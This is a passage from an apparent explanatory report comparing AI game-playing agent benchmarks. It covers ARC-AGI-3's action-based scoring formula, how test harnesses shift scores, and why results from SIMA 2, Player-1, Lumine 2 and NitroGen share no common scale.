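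- **Generating new worlds.** SIMA 2 also explored photorealistic scenes that another model, Genie 3, had just created. The team judged these only qualitatively.
- **Keeping games private.** *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used 20 families of games that nobody had published. It acknowledges that models still know the underlying ideas, such as finding a path or matching shapes. The models in that study also received each game's source code, so they didn't have to discover the rules.

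### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games in ARC-AGI-3 to be unfamiliar, and they come without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions with that of a person who was also new to the game:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An unfinished level scores 0, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. If the person needed 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that an agent took many actions to solve the games or that it hardly solved them.

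When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verified results, which show that this run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost 9 points higher. Astra's best result is 21 points above Fable's, but these figures don't show what Fable would score with a setup adapted to it.

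The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to a game. It can determine, for example, how the model receives the screen and how much earlier play it can consult. Luo and colleagues also found that results on game benchmarks depend on the harness. In Gym-V, a model that saw only the current screen barely improved at Sokoban, while models that also saw their last few moves learned it. Models also largely failed to learn Sokoban when the prompt left out the rules.

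Astra's two scores differ by 30 points even though the model was the same, so each score reflects both the model and the setup. The adapted score is more useful to someone choosing a complete system, while the standard score is fairer for comparing models.

The games also became more familiar between March and November. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reports its results on them separately because models may have learned about them. Developers could also practise on similar games. The rise to 100% is a real gain in ability at this kind of game, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to other kinds.

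### Why the scores have no common scale

The tests differ in what earns credit and in what the result is compared with.

| Test | What earns credit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft | Carrying out an instruction | The first SIMA |
| NitroGen after fine-tuning | Completing a task | A network trained from scratch |
| Odysseus in Super Mario Bros. | Distance travelled | The same model before game training |
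| Player-1 in Minecraft | Completing a task within 1,000 steps | Other agents and earlier stages of training |
| Lumine 2 in Phantom Liberty | Finishing the storyline | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Completing levels in few actions | People new to the game |

Relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting point. An improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 10% to 15.2% or from 50% to 76%. Player-1's rise from 10.5% to 38.3% in Minecraft is a gain of 28 percentage points, or 264% in relative terms.

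Scores also depend on whether partial progress counts. The larger Player-1 model completed 17.3% of GameWorld attempts, but its average progress was 38.8%. Luo and colleagues note that agents often advance towards a goal without reaching it, even when the game pauses while they think.

Completing a game can also mean different things. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) presents Buddy, an agent that finished a game's main quest line with combat skipped and with direct access to the game's internal data. Lumine 2 had to fight and could see only the screen.

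Completion times are also hard to compare. Faisal compares Lumine 2's 23.7 hours in Cyberpunk 2077 with about 27.3 for the average player, but a person may spend some of that time exploring or enjoying the scenery. An average completion time would also leave out failed runs, because a run that never reaches the end has no completion time.

The normalisation formula used for Atari can't solve these problems without a random score and a human score for every game, measured with the same controls and time limit. It also works poorly for a storyline that an agent either finishes or doesn't. Running the agents on the same tasks is more informative. Ouyang and colleagues did this with seven existing agents, but their results don't produce a single ranking either. NitroGen had the second-highest success rate of the seven on GameWorld but came last in Minecraft, where it failed all 2,400 attempts,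 probably because each Minecraft task came as a written instruction and NitroGen can't take text as input.
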